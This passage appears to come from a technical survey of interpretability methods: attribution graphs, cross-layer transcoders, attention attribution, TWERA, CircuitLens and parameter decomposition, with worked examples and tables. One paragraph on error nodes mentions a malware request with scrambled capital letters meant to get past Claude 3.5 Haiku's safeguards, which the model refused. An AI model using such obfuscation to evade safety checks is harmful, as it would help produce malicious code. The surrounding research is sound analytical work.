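Suppose a logit receives 3 from feature P and −1 from feature Q. P receives 2 from a token's embedding and 2 from an error, and Q receives 1 from the same embedding. The influence is then 0.75 for P and 0.25 for Q. It is 0.75 × 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.625 for the embedding and 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.375 for the error. These sum to 2. The rule keeps only P and the embedding, which account for 69% of the total, because adding the error would bring the share to 87.5%.

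Q lowers the logit but has a positive influence because the method uses absolute values. Influence therefore measures how involved a node is, not whether it raises or lowers the logit. Two large contributions that cancel, like the position weights of the line-break feature described earlier, would both rank high.

Dividing each edge by the total into its target also makes the ranking independent of the units' scale. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026), which applies the method to a model that also takes images, instead drops every edge whose size is below a fixed cutoff. This is simpler, but a target with ten times the scale would keep many more of its edges.

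How much of the graph remains after pruning depends on the thresholds. The table gives the results for a prompt that abbreviates "The International Advanced Security Group". Completeness is the share of the important nodes' input that comes from nodes still in the graph rather than from errors or pruned nodes.

| Share of influence kept | Nodes left | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 236 | 0.87 |
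| 90% | 137 | 0.83 |
| 80% (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 70% | 27 | 0.58 |

Completeness falls steadily as nodes are removed, so there seems to be no natural boundary between the nodes that matter and the rest. Pruning can generally remove about nine in ten nodes while reducing the explained behaviour by only 20%. A pruned graph still often has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges.

A stricter measure, the replacement score, is the share of influence on the answer that starts at the prompt's tokens instead of at errors. In the small example above, it is 0.625. On a prompt about patent interviews, the CLT graph scored 0.61, so more than a third of the influence on the answer came from errors. The graph from ordinary transcoders scored 0.37, although its completeness was almost the same as the CLT graph's (0.78 and 0.80).

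Replacement scores are comparable only between graphs with similar numbers of active features. As Shabalin and Piotrowski point out, a graph that includes all of a model's MLP neurons scores 1.0 because it leaves no error, but is not sparse. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) compared four kinds of transcoder on 100 prompts. A JumpReLU design came second on replacement score although it reconstructed the MLPs worst. The paper attributes this ranking to the design's larger number of active features, 452 per token compared with 360.

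A small graph may not require transcoders. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) replaces every nonlinearity in the model with a linear approximation that holds on the given input, then computes attributions for ordinary MLP neurons. About 200 neurons were enough to reproduce the behaviour almost perfectly. Neurons had looked less sparse than SAE features under an older attribution method, so part of that difference came from the method. Neurons are still hard to interpret, however.

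### How the model completes an acronym

Given the text "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", the 18-layer model continues with "DAG". The graph for this answer has three main paths, starting at features for the words "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group". Each path leads to features that promote the word's first letter in the right place. For instance, the "Analytics" features contribute to "say _A" and "say DA_" features, which contribute to "say DAG" features and then to the logit. Other features indicate that the text is in an acronym and that the acronym already has an N.

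The word "National" has almost no influence in the graph. The researchers suspect it matters mainly by directing attention, which the graph does not explain.

Several features often play the same role. Three respond to "Digital" in different contexts and with different capitalisation, but on this prompt all three matter only because the word starts with a D. The researchers group such features by hand into "supernodes", and their published diagrams show only some of these. They chose not to measure how much of the model's behaviour the diagrams explain, because the diagrams leave out features that are necessary but uninteresting. Each diagram is therefore a hypothesis that has to be tested by experiments on the original model.

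In these experiments, the researchers set every feature in a group to the negative of its value. Suppressing either "Digital" or "Analytics" weakened the "say DA_" features, as the graph implies. Suppressing "say _A" hardly changed the answer, partly because that group has one feature while "say D_" has six. An effect appeared only when they set the feature to minus five times its value.

### How well the graphs predict interventions

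An experiment of this kind fixes the MLP outputs over a chosen range of layers at values that include the change, then runs the rest of the model normally, except that attention patterns stay fixed. A feature's effect on its direct targets then follows almost automatically, because an edge is defined as the effect of the source's decoder on the target's encoder. The experiment is therefore mainly a test of indirect effects. If A excites B and B excites C, suppressing A will almost certainly weaken B, but it may not weaken C.

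The researchers also chose the range of layers that had the largest effect on the answer, and they often had to set features to negative multiples of their values to get a clear result. Both choices make success more likely, so the case studies are better evidence for the direction of an effect than for its size.

For the prompt 36 + 59, the attribution graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku has one path for the last digit of the sum and others for its approximate size. Suppressing the "ends in 6" features changed the answer from 95 to 98. The tens digit stayed the same, and the last digit became 8, as if the model had added 9 to 9. By the same reasoning, suppressing the "ends in 9" features should have given 92, from 6 + 6, but it gave 91. These results support the separation into paths, but the graph was not enough to predict the exact answers.

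The researchers also ran two broader tests. In the first, they removed each feature in the graphs of 20 prompts, one at a time, and compared the effect on each later feature with the removed feature's influence on it in the graph. The rank correlation was 0.72, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Influence also predicted the effect on the model's output better than the direct edge to the logit or the feature's activation did.

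In the second test, they made the same change in the local replacement model and the original, then compared the effects. One layer later, the effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, and the squared error relative to the true effect was about 0.4. The discrepancies grew considerably over further layers, more in the sizes of the effects than in their directions. An edge that spans many layers is therefore less reliable than one that spans a few, even though both count as a single step in a CLT graph.

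### Inactive features and errors

Researchers have to add inactive features to a graph by hand and guess which ones matter. To study how Haiku recognises names, researchers compared prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about an invented "Michael Batkin", and looked at features that were active on at least one prompt of each pair. This method requires knowing in advance what to compare.

Error nodes have no incoming edges, so a path traced back from the output ends when it reaches one. The researchers give the extreme example of a request to write malware, with its capital letters scrambled to get past the model's safeguards. Haiku refused, but almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were errors, so the researchers could not trace where the refusal came from. The CLT had probably seen little text like this in training, and unusual prompts are often the ones a researcher most wants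 to explain.

### Explaining where attention looks

The original graph for the "Aunt Sally" text does not explain why the model looked at "Sally". Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, filled this gap by attributing attention scores to pairs of features. The query and the key each depend linearly on the stream at one position. If SAE features describe the stream at both positions, then the score is

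$$\text{score} = \sum_i \sum_j a_i\, a_j \left(v_i^{\top} W_{QK}\, v_j\right) + \text{terms with biases and errors} ,$$

where $i$ runs over the features at the query position, $j$ over those at the key position, $v$ is a feature's decoder vector, and $W_{QK}$ combines the head's query and key matrices. The researchers list these terms by size.

For "Aunt Sally", the researchers found that the heads which copy "Sally" forward attend to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. Other heads had already copied the fact that the last word was "Aunt" to the position of "Sally". The researchers then weakened the "name of an aunt or uncle" features at that position, but only in the attention computation of between 3% and 10% of the model's heads. The model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted common names for aunts instead. They had to change many heads because others compensated.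 When they held the attention of the remaining heads fixed, changing fewer than half as many was enough.

They also confirmed a guess about the multiple-choice question on the end of World War II. The heads that find the answer respond to "correct answer" features, and respond more strongly when the context calls for choosing between options.

Pairs of features explain why a head attended to a position, but researchers also need to know which heads carried a particular edge. This is impractical with transcoders because an edge can pass through many chains of heads. If each layer has 10 heads and the features are 5 layers apart, the edge can go through any of the 10 heads or stay in the residual stream at each layer, which gives 11⁵ = 161,051 routes. Kamath and colleagues therefore trained SAEs on the residual stream at every layer and drew edges only between neighbouring layers, so each route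 passes through at most one head.

The drawback is that edges now pass through real MLPs, so the effect of one feature on another is no longer a fixed weight times an activation. The researchers acknowledge that such attributions may be uninterpretable or apply only to the given prompt. They also have no automatic way to explain why a head did not attend to the other positions, although the scores of all positions determine how the head divides a fixed total of attention.

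Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, changed the model itself by adding a gate to every pair of positions in every attention head. Each gate is open with a probability that depends on the match between query and key, and a closed gate sets the attention between its two positions to exactly zero. They then continued training to open as few gates as possible while keeping the prediction loss below a set limit. The pressure to close gates adjusts automatically, easing when the loss rises above the limit.

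The sparse version of GPT-2 small kept 0.22% of its possible attention links, with a target loss of 3.50, compared with 3.48 for the original. OLMo-7B kept 0.44%, with a target loss of 2.29, compared with 2.25. On a task of copying a string of letters, it took 9 attention heads to reproduce 90% of the sparse GPT-2's preference for the right answer, compared with 61 for the original.

The researchers trained one CLT on the sparse GPT-2 and another on the original, and built ten attribution graphs for each. Accounting for 90% of an edge took on average 16.1 times fewer query–key pairs and 3.4 times fewer heads in the sparse model. Closed gates contribute exactly zero, so the researchers could skip them, which cut the time for this computation from several hours to several minutes per graph.

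For the prompt "The opposite of 'large' is", five heads in the retrained model accounted for 80% of the connection from "large" to "small", compared with more than forty in the original model. These graphs describe only the retrained model, which may work differently from the original even though its loss is similar. The attribution graph results come from GPT-2 alone because CLTs for the larger model would have taken too much compute to train.

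### Shortcuts in cross-layer transcoders

A CLT can turn a multi-step computation into a single step. The researchers who reported this problem built a tiny network by hand to compute "(a XOR b) AND (c XOR d)", which is true when a differs from b and c differs from d. The first layer makes the two comparisons, and a single neuron in the second layer combines them.

A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) trained on all 16 possible inputs reconstructed both layers perfectly but never used a second-layer feature. Its first-layer features responded to whole combinations of inputs and wrote the final answer directly. An ordinary transcoder learned the two steps correctly.

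This happens because the sparsity penalty applies to the length of all of a feature's decoder vectors joined together. If a feature writes vectors of length 1 to nine layers, the joined vector has length 3, while nine separate features that each write one such vector have a total length of 9. The tanh in the penalty makes the difference larger because it never exceeds 1. A feature that is already strongly active can write to another layer with almost no increase in the penalty, but a new feature in that layer would add to it.

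In real language models, the evidence is indirect. In a CLT for GPT-2 small, the first layer often had more than three times as many active features as later layers, while ordinary transcoders trained in the same way had similar numbers across layers. The two methods also gave different explanations for how Gemma 2 2B continues the MIT software licence with "sell". The ordinary transcoders had features for present-tense verbs that contributed to the prediction, and suppressing them changed "sell" to "selling". The same features also worked in a made-up licence. The researchers found no counterpart in the CLT, which made the answer look like pure memorisation.

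Nobody knows the true mechanism, so the CLT could be right. The toy network is also unusually easy to memorise because it has only 16 inputs. But the general point seems sound, and Ameisen and colleagues noticed it in their Copenhagen example. Ordinary transcoders show Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforcing each other from layer to layer, but the CLT graph leaves this out. So a short path in a CLT graph does not show that the model takes few steps.

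A simple remedy would be to penalise each decoder vector separately, so that the penalty for writing to nine layers is nine times the penalty for writing to one. One person who tried this on Qwen 3 saw little change in how the active features were spread over the layers.

### A replication on a known circuit

In *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, the interpretability company Goodfire tested the method on the greater-than task, which other researchers had already analysed in GPT-2 small. Goodfire trained a CLT with about 590,000 features, of which 79 were active per token on average. The replacement model's predictions matched the original's on 59% of tokens. The team built one graph, for the prompt "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", and examined its most influential features on about 100 versions of the prompt with different years.

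Some of the features promote larger numbers, as expected. But the top feature for the answer "18" promotes numbers above 60 almost regardless of the starting year, whereas the neurons in the earlier analysis respond to that year. Another feature affects the prediction only when the starting year is 11. One of the more influential features promotes small numbers, which is the wrong direction for the task.

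The most surprising feature promotes even numbers after an odd year. In ordinary text, it activates between opposites, such as on "and" in "pros and cons".

The replication supports the claim that the method finds relevant features without much manual work, since the team did not need the specially designed interventions of the earlier study. It gives weaker support for the circuit as a whole, which was messier than the known one. This may be partly because the team chose features on a single prompt. Dunefsky and colleagues analyzed the same task but chose features by how much their activations varied over 100 prompts, which would remove a feature that is equally active on all of them.

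### Features close to the cutoff

An attribution graph includes only the features that are active on the prompt, but an intervention can change which features are active. Li (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, measured how often this happens, using pairs of TopK SAEs at neighbouring layers of small Pythia models. Each SAE keeps the 16 or 32 features with the highest scores at each token. Li removed one feature at the first layer and checked which features the second SAE then kept.

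The selection changed in 74% to 89% of cases, depending on the pair. The features that entered or left accounted for most of the total change, because a feature that enters jumps from zero to about the cutoff value, however small the push was. An ordinary graph predicts no change for a previously inactive feature.

Li proposes a "margin graph", which predicts the new score of every feature, including the inactive ones, and then selects the top features again. On the main pair, the typical error of the predicted change fell from 0.739 to 0.121, on a scale where 0 is perfect and 1 is the error from predicting no change.

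For a pair of SAEs with ordinary ReLUs, the standard graph had an error of only 0.075, and the margin graph lowered it to 0.022. A ReLU feature's activation rises from zero without a jump when it crosses its threshold, so the standard graph has no jump to miss. The CLTs of Ameisen and colleagues use JumpReLUs, which do jump, but each feature has its own threshold and does not deactivate another when it becomes active. Li did not test JumpReLU features or transcoders, so the size of the problem for the graphs of Ameisen and colleagues is unknown.

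Better prediction of features did not lead to better prediction of the model's behaviour. Li put the predicted activations back into the model and measured its preference for the verb form that agrees with the subject. The margin graph's error was 0.285, compared with 0.146 for the standard graph and 0.237 for predicting no change. When one feature replaces another in the selection, the SAE's output changes more than the model's activations do. In the model, a change in the SAE's reconstruction error cancels the excess, but the test held that error fixed. Many of the features that enter or leave the selection therefore reflect the SAE's selection rule more than the model.

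The cutoff also affects comparisons between graphs. Li trained SAEs from different random starting weights and tried to rebuild one's graph from another's. Combining the other SAE's features recovered 85% of the graph, by squared size, when all of them could be used, but 47% when only the active ones could. Adding back the tenth of inactive features closest to the cutoff recovered 73% of that drop, compared with 11% for a random tenth. Two graphs of the same computation can therefore look quite different because small differences in scores change which features appear as nodes.

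## From single prompts to general claims

An attribution graph describes one prompt. Suppose a researcher builds graphs for 100 prompts about sport, and in all of them a "Michael Jordan" feature contributes to a "basketball" feature. The graphs show that the model uses this connection on those prompts, but they cannot show that it never uses some other connection into the "basketball" feature. An edge can be missing because a feature was inactive or because the researcher pruned the edge, and on another prompt the feature may be active or the edge may be kept.

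Testing more prompts narrows the gap only slowly. If an event has not occurred in $n$ independent trials, we can be 95% confident that its rate is below about $3/n$. A connection missing from all 100 graphs might therefore still matter on up to about 3% of such prompts. The calculation does not apply to prompts of a different kind.

Averaging over prompts also understates connections that are rarely active but have large effects when they are. A connection that contributes 8 on one token in 10,000 and nothing on the rest has an average contribution of 0.0008. A connection that contributes 0.01 on every token has an average more than ten times as large, although it never has a noticeable effect. A researcher who relies on the average could therefore miss a rare but important connection, such as one that makes a model refuse a dangerous request.

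A weight of exactly zero between two transcoder features would show that one has no direct effect on the other for any input, but interference makes nearly all of these weights non-zero. Researchers have therefore tried to combine the fixed weights with evidence from many inputs.

### Scaling a weight by how often it is used

Ameisen and colleagues call the fixed weights between their features "global weights". When they ranked the connections of a "say a game name" feature in their 18-layer model by weight, many of the strongest led to unrelated features. They then multiplied each weight by statistics on how active its two features are. For a source $j$ and a target $i$, the expected residual attribution (ERA) is

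$$V^{\text{ERA}}_{ij} = \mathbb{E}\big[\mathbf{1}(a_i>0)\,a_j\big]\,V_{ij} ,$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over a large sample of tokens and $\mathbf{1}(a_i>0)$ is 1 when the target is active and 0 otherwise. This is the average contribution that the source makes to the target through the residual stream. Weak activations often have several meanings, so the researchers prefer a version that gives more weight to tokens where the target is strongly active. They call it target-weighted expected residual attribution (TWERA):

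$$V^{\text{TWERA}}_{ij} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\left[a_i\,a_j\right]}{\mathbb{E}\left[a_i\right]}\,V_{ij} .$$

The fraction is the source's average activation, weighted by the target's activation at each token. Dividing by $\mathbb{E}[a_i]$ also prevents a target from getting small values merely because it is rarely active.

Suppose that in a sample of 10,000 tokens, the target has activation 10 on 10 tokens, activation 1 on another 90, and is inactive on the rest.

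| Source | Weight | Source's activation | ERA | TWERA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 2 on the target's 10 strong tokens | 0.001 | 0.53 |
| B | 0.5 | 2 on the target's 90 weak tokens | 0.009 | 0.47 |
| C | 3 | Only on tokens where the target is inactive | 0 | 0 |
| D | 0.02 | 20 on every token | 0.004 | 0.40 |
| E | −4 | On 500 tokens, where it keeps the target inactive | 0 | 0 |

Both measures remove source C, which has the largest positive weight but never contributes to an active target. ERA scores B nine times as high as A because B is present on more tokens, while TWERA gives them similar scores.

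Source D's weight is 25 times smaller than A's, but its TWERA is nearly as large because D is always active. Ameisen and colleagues also found many extremely small weights with large TWERA values in their model. Besides removing interference, TWERA therefore changes which of the remaining connections look important, and the new order depends heavily on the text in the sample.

Source E has a real effect, but its score is zero, like C's. A feature that reliably suppresses another is never active at the same time as its target, so any filter based on joint activity will discard it. Ameisen and colleagues regard this as the equivalent, for general claims, of their attribution graphs leaving out inactive features.

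Both measures can still give a low score to a connection that is strong on only a few tokens. Suppose a target is equally active on 1,000 tokens, and a source with a weight of 2 is active on only one of them, with an activation of 4. The source contributes 8 on that token, but its TWERA is 0.008, a fiftieth of D's. Both measures also leave out contributions that pass through attention heads.

Ranking by TWERA made the connections of the "say a game name" feature much easier to understand. It kept the sensible connections that already had large weights, such as one to a feature for ultimate frisbee, and removed many unrelated ones. But the researchers judged this by looking at the features, which is weaker evidence than predicting the effect of an intervention on new text. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* uses ERA and TWERA as proxies for effectiveness, assuming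 that a large effect inside the model also reaches its output.

### Features that never fire together

Ameisen and colleagues also measured how many weights could matter. They sampled 1,000 features that had appeared in their graphs for addition problems, spread evenly over the layers, and computed the weights of all their connections. They then checked about 150 million tokens of the transcoder's training text to see whether both features of a pair were ever active on the same token.

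Most of the strongest negative weights joined features that were never active together, as did a significant proportion of the positive weights above the 99.9999th percentile. A strong negative weight may itself prevent the two features from being active together.

By the rule above, if two features are never active together in 150 million tokens, they are probably active together on fewer than one token in 50 million. The true limit is higher because neighbouring tokens are not independent, and it holds only for text like the sample. Ameisen and colleagues say the result suggests interference but accept that they may have missed the crucial tokens. They draw this conclusion about the 18-layer model, but the later note on interference in a one-layer transformer attributes the finding to Claude 3.5 Haiku, so it is unclear how much of this evidence concerns Haiku.

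### Addition, where a researcher can try every input

Ameisen and colleagues had more success when they restricted the inputs. They ran Claude 3.5 Haiku on all 10,000 prompts of the form "calc: a+b=" with both numbers between 0 and 99, and kept only the features that were active on at least 10 of them. They could then plot each feature's activation for every pair of numbers, which describes the feature completely on these problems. Most of the weights between these features made sense.

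The features fall into three main groups. Some respond to one of the two numbers, such as any number ending in 6. "Lookup table" features respond to a combination, such as one number ending in 6 and the other in 9. "Sum" features respond to a property of the answer, such as ending in 5. The sum features for answers ending in 5 receive input from the lookup table features for 6 + 9, 7 + 8 and so on. The graph for 36 + 59 could show only the input from the 6 + 9 feature.

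The lookup features are a necessary step, as a short argument demonstrates. Before its threshold, a feature that reads the two numbers directly is a sum of one term for each number, so its pre-activation $h$ satisfies

$$h(1,4) + h(2,3) = h(1,3) + h(2,4) .$$

If a feature gets its input directly from features for single numbers, its inputs on 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 have the same sum as its inputs on 1 + 3 and 2 + 4. If the feature has a threshold of zero and is active on both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, the first two inputs are positive. At least one of the other two must then be positive, so the feature is also active on 1 + 3 or 2 + 4. A feature for "the sum is 5" therefore cannot come directly from features for single numbers.

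This general claim about a circuit covers far more problems than a single attribution graph does, but the researchers tested it less widely than they stated it. They intervened on 36 + 59, where suppressing one group of features gave the expected wrong answer and suppressing another did not. They did not report using the weights to predict how interventions would affect other sums. The 10,000 prompts also share one format, so the result may not apply to numbers written as words or to a column of figures in a table.

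Addition also showed that labelling features from ordinary text can give wrong labels. The researchers mistook a 6 + 9 feature for a "sum ends in 5" feature because the text that followed was consistent with both, and only the complete plot distinguished them. A complete plot isn't possible for ordinary language, because nobody can list every input. The researchers also found most global connections difficult to understand. One exception was a set of "harmful request" features in Haiku, whose global inputs included features for many specific kinds of harm.

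### Starting from the weights and checking on the model

WeightLens, Golimblevskaia and colleagues' method for turning static weights into lists of tokens, keeps only tokens that also activate the feature when the model runs. A token becomes a candidate if its weight is at least 4 standard deviations above the average in GPT-2, or 4.5 in two larger models. The method processes layers in order, so a feature can also inherit candidate tokens from earlier features with unusually large weights to it.

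The method assumes that a token with strong fixed connections to a feature should activate it in any context, or in none. The check covers only a few contexts, so a token that passes may still fail to activate the feature in another sentence. If no tokens pass, the feature gets no description.

| Model | Features with a description that passed the check |
|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 58.8% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 32.7% |
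| Llama-3.2-1B | 25.4% |

In the two larger models, the share was highest in the early layers and fell in the middle ones, where features depend more on context. The method explains single features, not the circuits they form, and these percentages are an upper limit on how much it can explain.

Golimblevskaia and colleagues then tested the descriptions on text that the method had not used, for about 250 features per layer of Gemma-2-2B. They measured whether each feature was active on new text that a language model wrote from its description, and whether it was mostly inactive on text that did not fit the description. Compared with descriptions written from a feature's strongest activations, the weight-based descriptions did as well or better on the first test but worse on the second.

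The first test supports the claim that the listed tokens activate the feature. The second test checks whether anything else does, and the weights left out many of the contexts that matter. A list of causes can be correct but too incomplete to summarize the feature well.

The researchers developed a second method, CircuitLens, for features that depend on context. It traces a feature's activation on many separate inputs and records which earlier features and attention heads contributed most. It then hides every token that did not contribute and gives the rest to a language model to describe.

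One feature in layer 12 of Gemma seemed to have no clear pattern based only on where it was active. Hiding the other tokens showed that it responded to things the text had already mentioned or had marked with words such as "this" or "former". A feature in layer 21 is active on "on" and certain verbs, but its main effect is to make the model write phrases such as "the basis of".

To generalize from single inputs, CircuitLens groups inputs that share contributors. It measures the similarity of two inputs by dividing the number of contributors they share by the number of distinct contributors across both. If one input has contributors P, Q and R and the other has Q, R and S, the similarity is 2/4, or 0.5. Features in layer 0 had 1.05 groups on average and those in layer 7 had 4.5, so a single circuit would describe a typical layer 7 feature poorly.

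CircuitLens oversamples rare cases when it chooses its inputs. It sorts a feature's activations into 20 bins by strength and gives each activation in a bin of size $n$ a sampling weight of $1/n^{0.9}$. A bin with 1,000 activations therefore gets about half as many samples as a bin with a million, whereas plain random sampling would give it a thousandth as many. But before grouping the inputs, the method discards any contributor that appears in too few of them. This removes noise, but also connections that are strong on only one or two inputs.

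The method still depends on the text it samples. Descriptions based on 2.3 billion tokens were the best, although those based on 24 million tokens sometimes beat older methods that used the larger set. Adding the tokens found by WeightLens made the results less sensitive to the choice of text. All the methods, including the older ones, scored low on a test of whether changing a feature changes the model's output as the feature's description implies. The researchers suspect that changing one transcoder feature has little effect because other features have similar effects.

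### Splitting the weights into reusable parts

Parameter decomposition instead divides the model's own weights into fixed parts and requires that only a few of them be necessary on each input. Braun and colleagues introduced the first version, attribution-based parameter decomposition, in early 2025. It uses gradients to estimate how much each part matters on an input, but each part is as large as the whole model, which makes the method computationally demanding. Stochastic parameter decomposition, from much the same group later that year, uses smaller parts and tests them by random ablation. Both papers dealt mainly with toy models. In 2026, Bushnaq and colleagues extended the approach to a whole language model with four layers and 67 million parameters, using a version called adversarial parameter decomposition.

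This latest version writes each weight matrix as a sum of simple matrices and a small remainder:

$$W = \sum_c u_c\,v_c^{\top} + \Delta .$$

Each part $c$ reads from one static direction, $v_c$, and writes to one static direction, $u_c$. The parts and the remainder $\Delta$ sum exactly to the original matrix.

Each part has a "causal importance" $g_c$ for each token, a number between 0 and 1 that depends on the input. A separate neural network learns to predict it from the model's activations. An importance of 1 means the part must stay at full strength, and an importance of 0 means a researcher can remove it, wholly or partly, without changing the output. Training tests this by multiplying each part by a number $m_c$ between $g_c$ and 1, running the model with the altered matrices, and penalising any change in its predictions. The remainder always has an importance of 0, so its multiplier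 can be anything from 0 to 1. Other penalties favour low importances and parts that matter on few tokens.

The last two versions differ mainly in how they choose multipliers. The stochastic method picks them at random within the allowed range, while the adversarial method also searches for the ones that do the most damage. Without such checks, two parts that cancel each other could both look unimportant. If one adds 3 to an output score and the other subtracts 3, removing both changes nothing, but removing either one changes the score by 3, so both count as important under the stricter rule.

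The rule also excludes decompositions that memorise inputs. Suppose a matrix should contribute 3 on every input. A false decomposition could have three parts that each contribute 3, each marked as important on a different input, and a fourth that contributes −6 and is never marked as important. The four parts add up to 3, and on each input the one important part also gives 3. But the three positive parts together give 9, and any one of them with the fourth gives −3. Random or adversarial multipliers would reveal these wrong totals.

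This would allow explanations of single inputs to add up to a general one. Let $S_1$ be the set of important parts on one input and $S_2$ the set on another. If we keep every part in either set and remove the rest, the model should still give the right output on both inputs. On the first input, the extra parts from $S_2$ are unimportant, so the rule allows us to keep them while removing the rest, and the same holds for the second input. A researcher could then combine many such sets to explain, say, how the model closes brackets. Attribution graphs have no comparable guarantee.

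### How far the guarantee holds

Bushnaq and colleagues split the model's 24 weight matrices into 38,912 parts, of which about 10,000 ended up in use. On average, 205 were important at each token. The original model's loss was 2.71. It rose to 2.84 with random multipliers, and to 2.94 when they kept only the parts with an importance above zero. The original model also had a loss of 2.94 about 12% of the way through its training.

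Adversarial multipliers did much more damage. The table gives the KL divergence from the original model's predictions after a given number of search steps.

| Steps of adversarial search | KL divergence |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

A model that gave all 50,277 tokens in the vocabulary equal probability would have a divergence of at most about 10.8, so some combinations of supposedly unimportant parts make the model much worse than uniform guessing. The guarantee holds for typical combinations but not for all.

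The researchers do not think that a decomposition should pass every such test. A determined search can add up small amounts of interference in circuits that are otherwise idle, and requiring a decomposition to withstand this might exclude descriptions that are good in practice. They have not settled how much robustness is enough, and suggest asking which combinations a researcher is likely to try. That seems reasonable for editing a model, but it makes the general claim depend on what people plan to do with it.

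Passing a test on a new prompt may not be enough, as one experiment illustrates. On "The princess lost her crown", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586 after "lost". Bushnaq and colleagues searched, without random or adversarial checks, for the smallest set of parts that still predicts "her", and found six. One group carries the information that a princess is female to the next position, and the other responds to the verb. The six parts gave "her" a probability of 0.895, and they still predicted it when "lady" replaced "princess".

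But when the researchers chose adversarial multipliers for the other parts, the probability fell below 0.0005. When the search included adversarial checks, it found a larger set of 150 parts, and the probability under the same kind of attack was 0.443. The small set could produce the answer and generalised to a similar prompt, but it left out the parts that suppress other answers. The researchers expect the same fault in many circuits that other methods find by masking.

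The larger sets do overlap between prompts. The set for "The prince lost his crown" has 160 parts, and 95 of them are also in the "princess" set at the same positions. This is some evidence of a shared mechanism, though the two sentences are nearly identical.

### Fixed parts that explain where attention looks

Parameter decomposition can also separate what is fixed in attention from what varies. For a query at position $t$ and a key at position $t'$, a head's attention score is

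$$\sum_{c,c'} \left(x_t \cdot v_c\right)\left(u_c^{\top} R_{\tau}\, u_{c'}\right)\left(v_{c'} \cdot x_{t'}\right) ,$$

where $c$ runs over the parts of the query matrix, $c'$ over those of the key matrix, and $x$ is the normalised residual stream. $R_\tau$ is a rotation that depends only on the distance $\tau$ between the positions. The middle factor is therefore the same for every text, and the outer factors measure how strongly the two parts respond on this one.

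Bushnaq and colleagues used this to explain why one query part, which responds to most forms of "to be" and similar verbs, is usually important only after words such as "it" or "there". According to the fixed factors, the part interacts strongly with just two key parts, one that responds to "it" and another that responds mainly to "there". When neither word occurs earlier in the text, the query has no match and little effect.

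The researchers then looked at the scores on particular prompts and found that the mechanism is less precise than the grammar it resembles. A verb late in a text sometimes attends to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence. They had derived the general rule from the fixed weights, and they found this error by running the model.

### Testing a general claim by editing the model

If a part has the same role wherever it matters, changing it should have a predictable effect on all text. Bushnaq and colleagues tried this with a part that responds to the first character of emoticons, such as the colon in ":)", but hardly responds to colons elsewhere. They replaced the direction it writes to with the direction for the token "o", so that the model would complete emoticons as surprised faces.

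The edit worked as intended. Its side effects were measured on text from the whole dataset and compared with those of LoRA, a standard method that trains a small adjustment to a weight matrix. LoRA adjustments trained on 10 examples had fewer side effects than the edit on text near the emoticons but more on text in general. Those trained on 947 examples did better on both.

This test covers far more text than an intervention on one prompt, and the researchers based the edit on a fixed part of the weights. But they chose the task because a few parts seemed to deal only with emoticons, and they describe the example as cherry-picked. They do not report a similar test for behaviour that depends on many parts, such as the pronoun prediction, which depends on 150.
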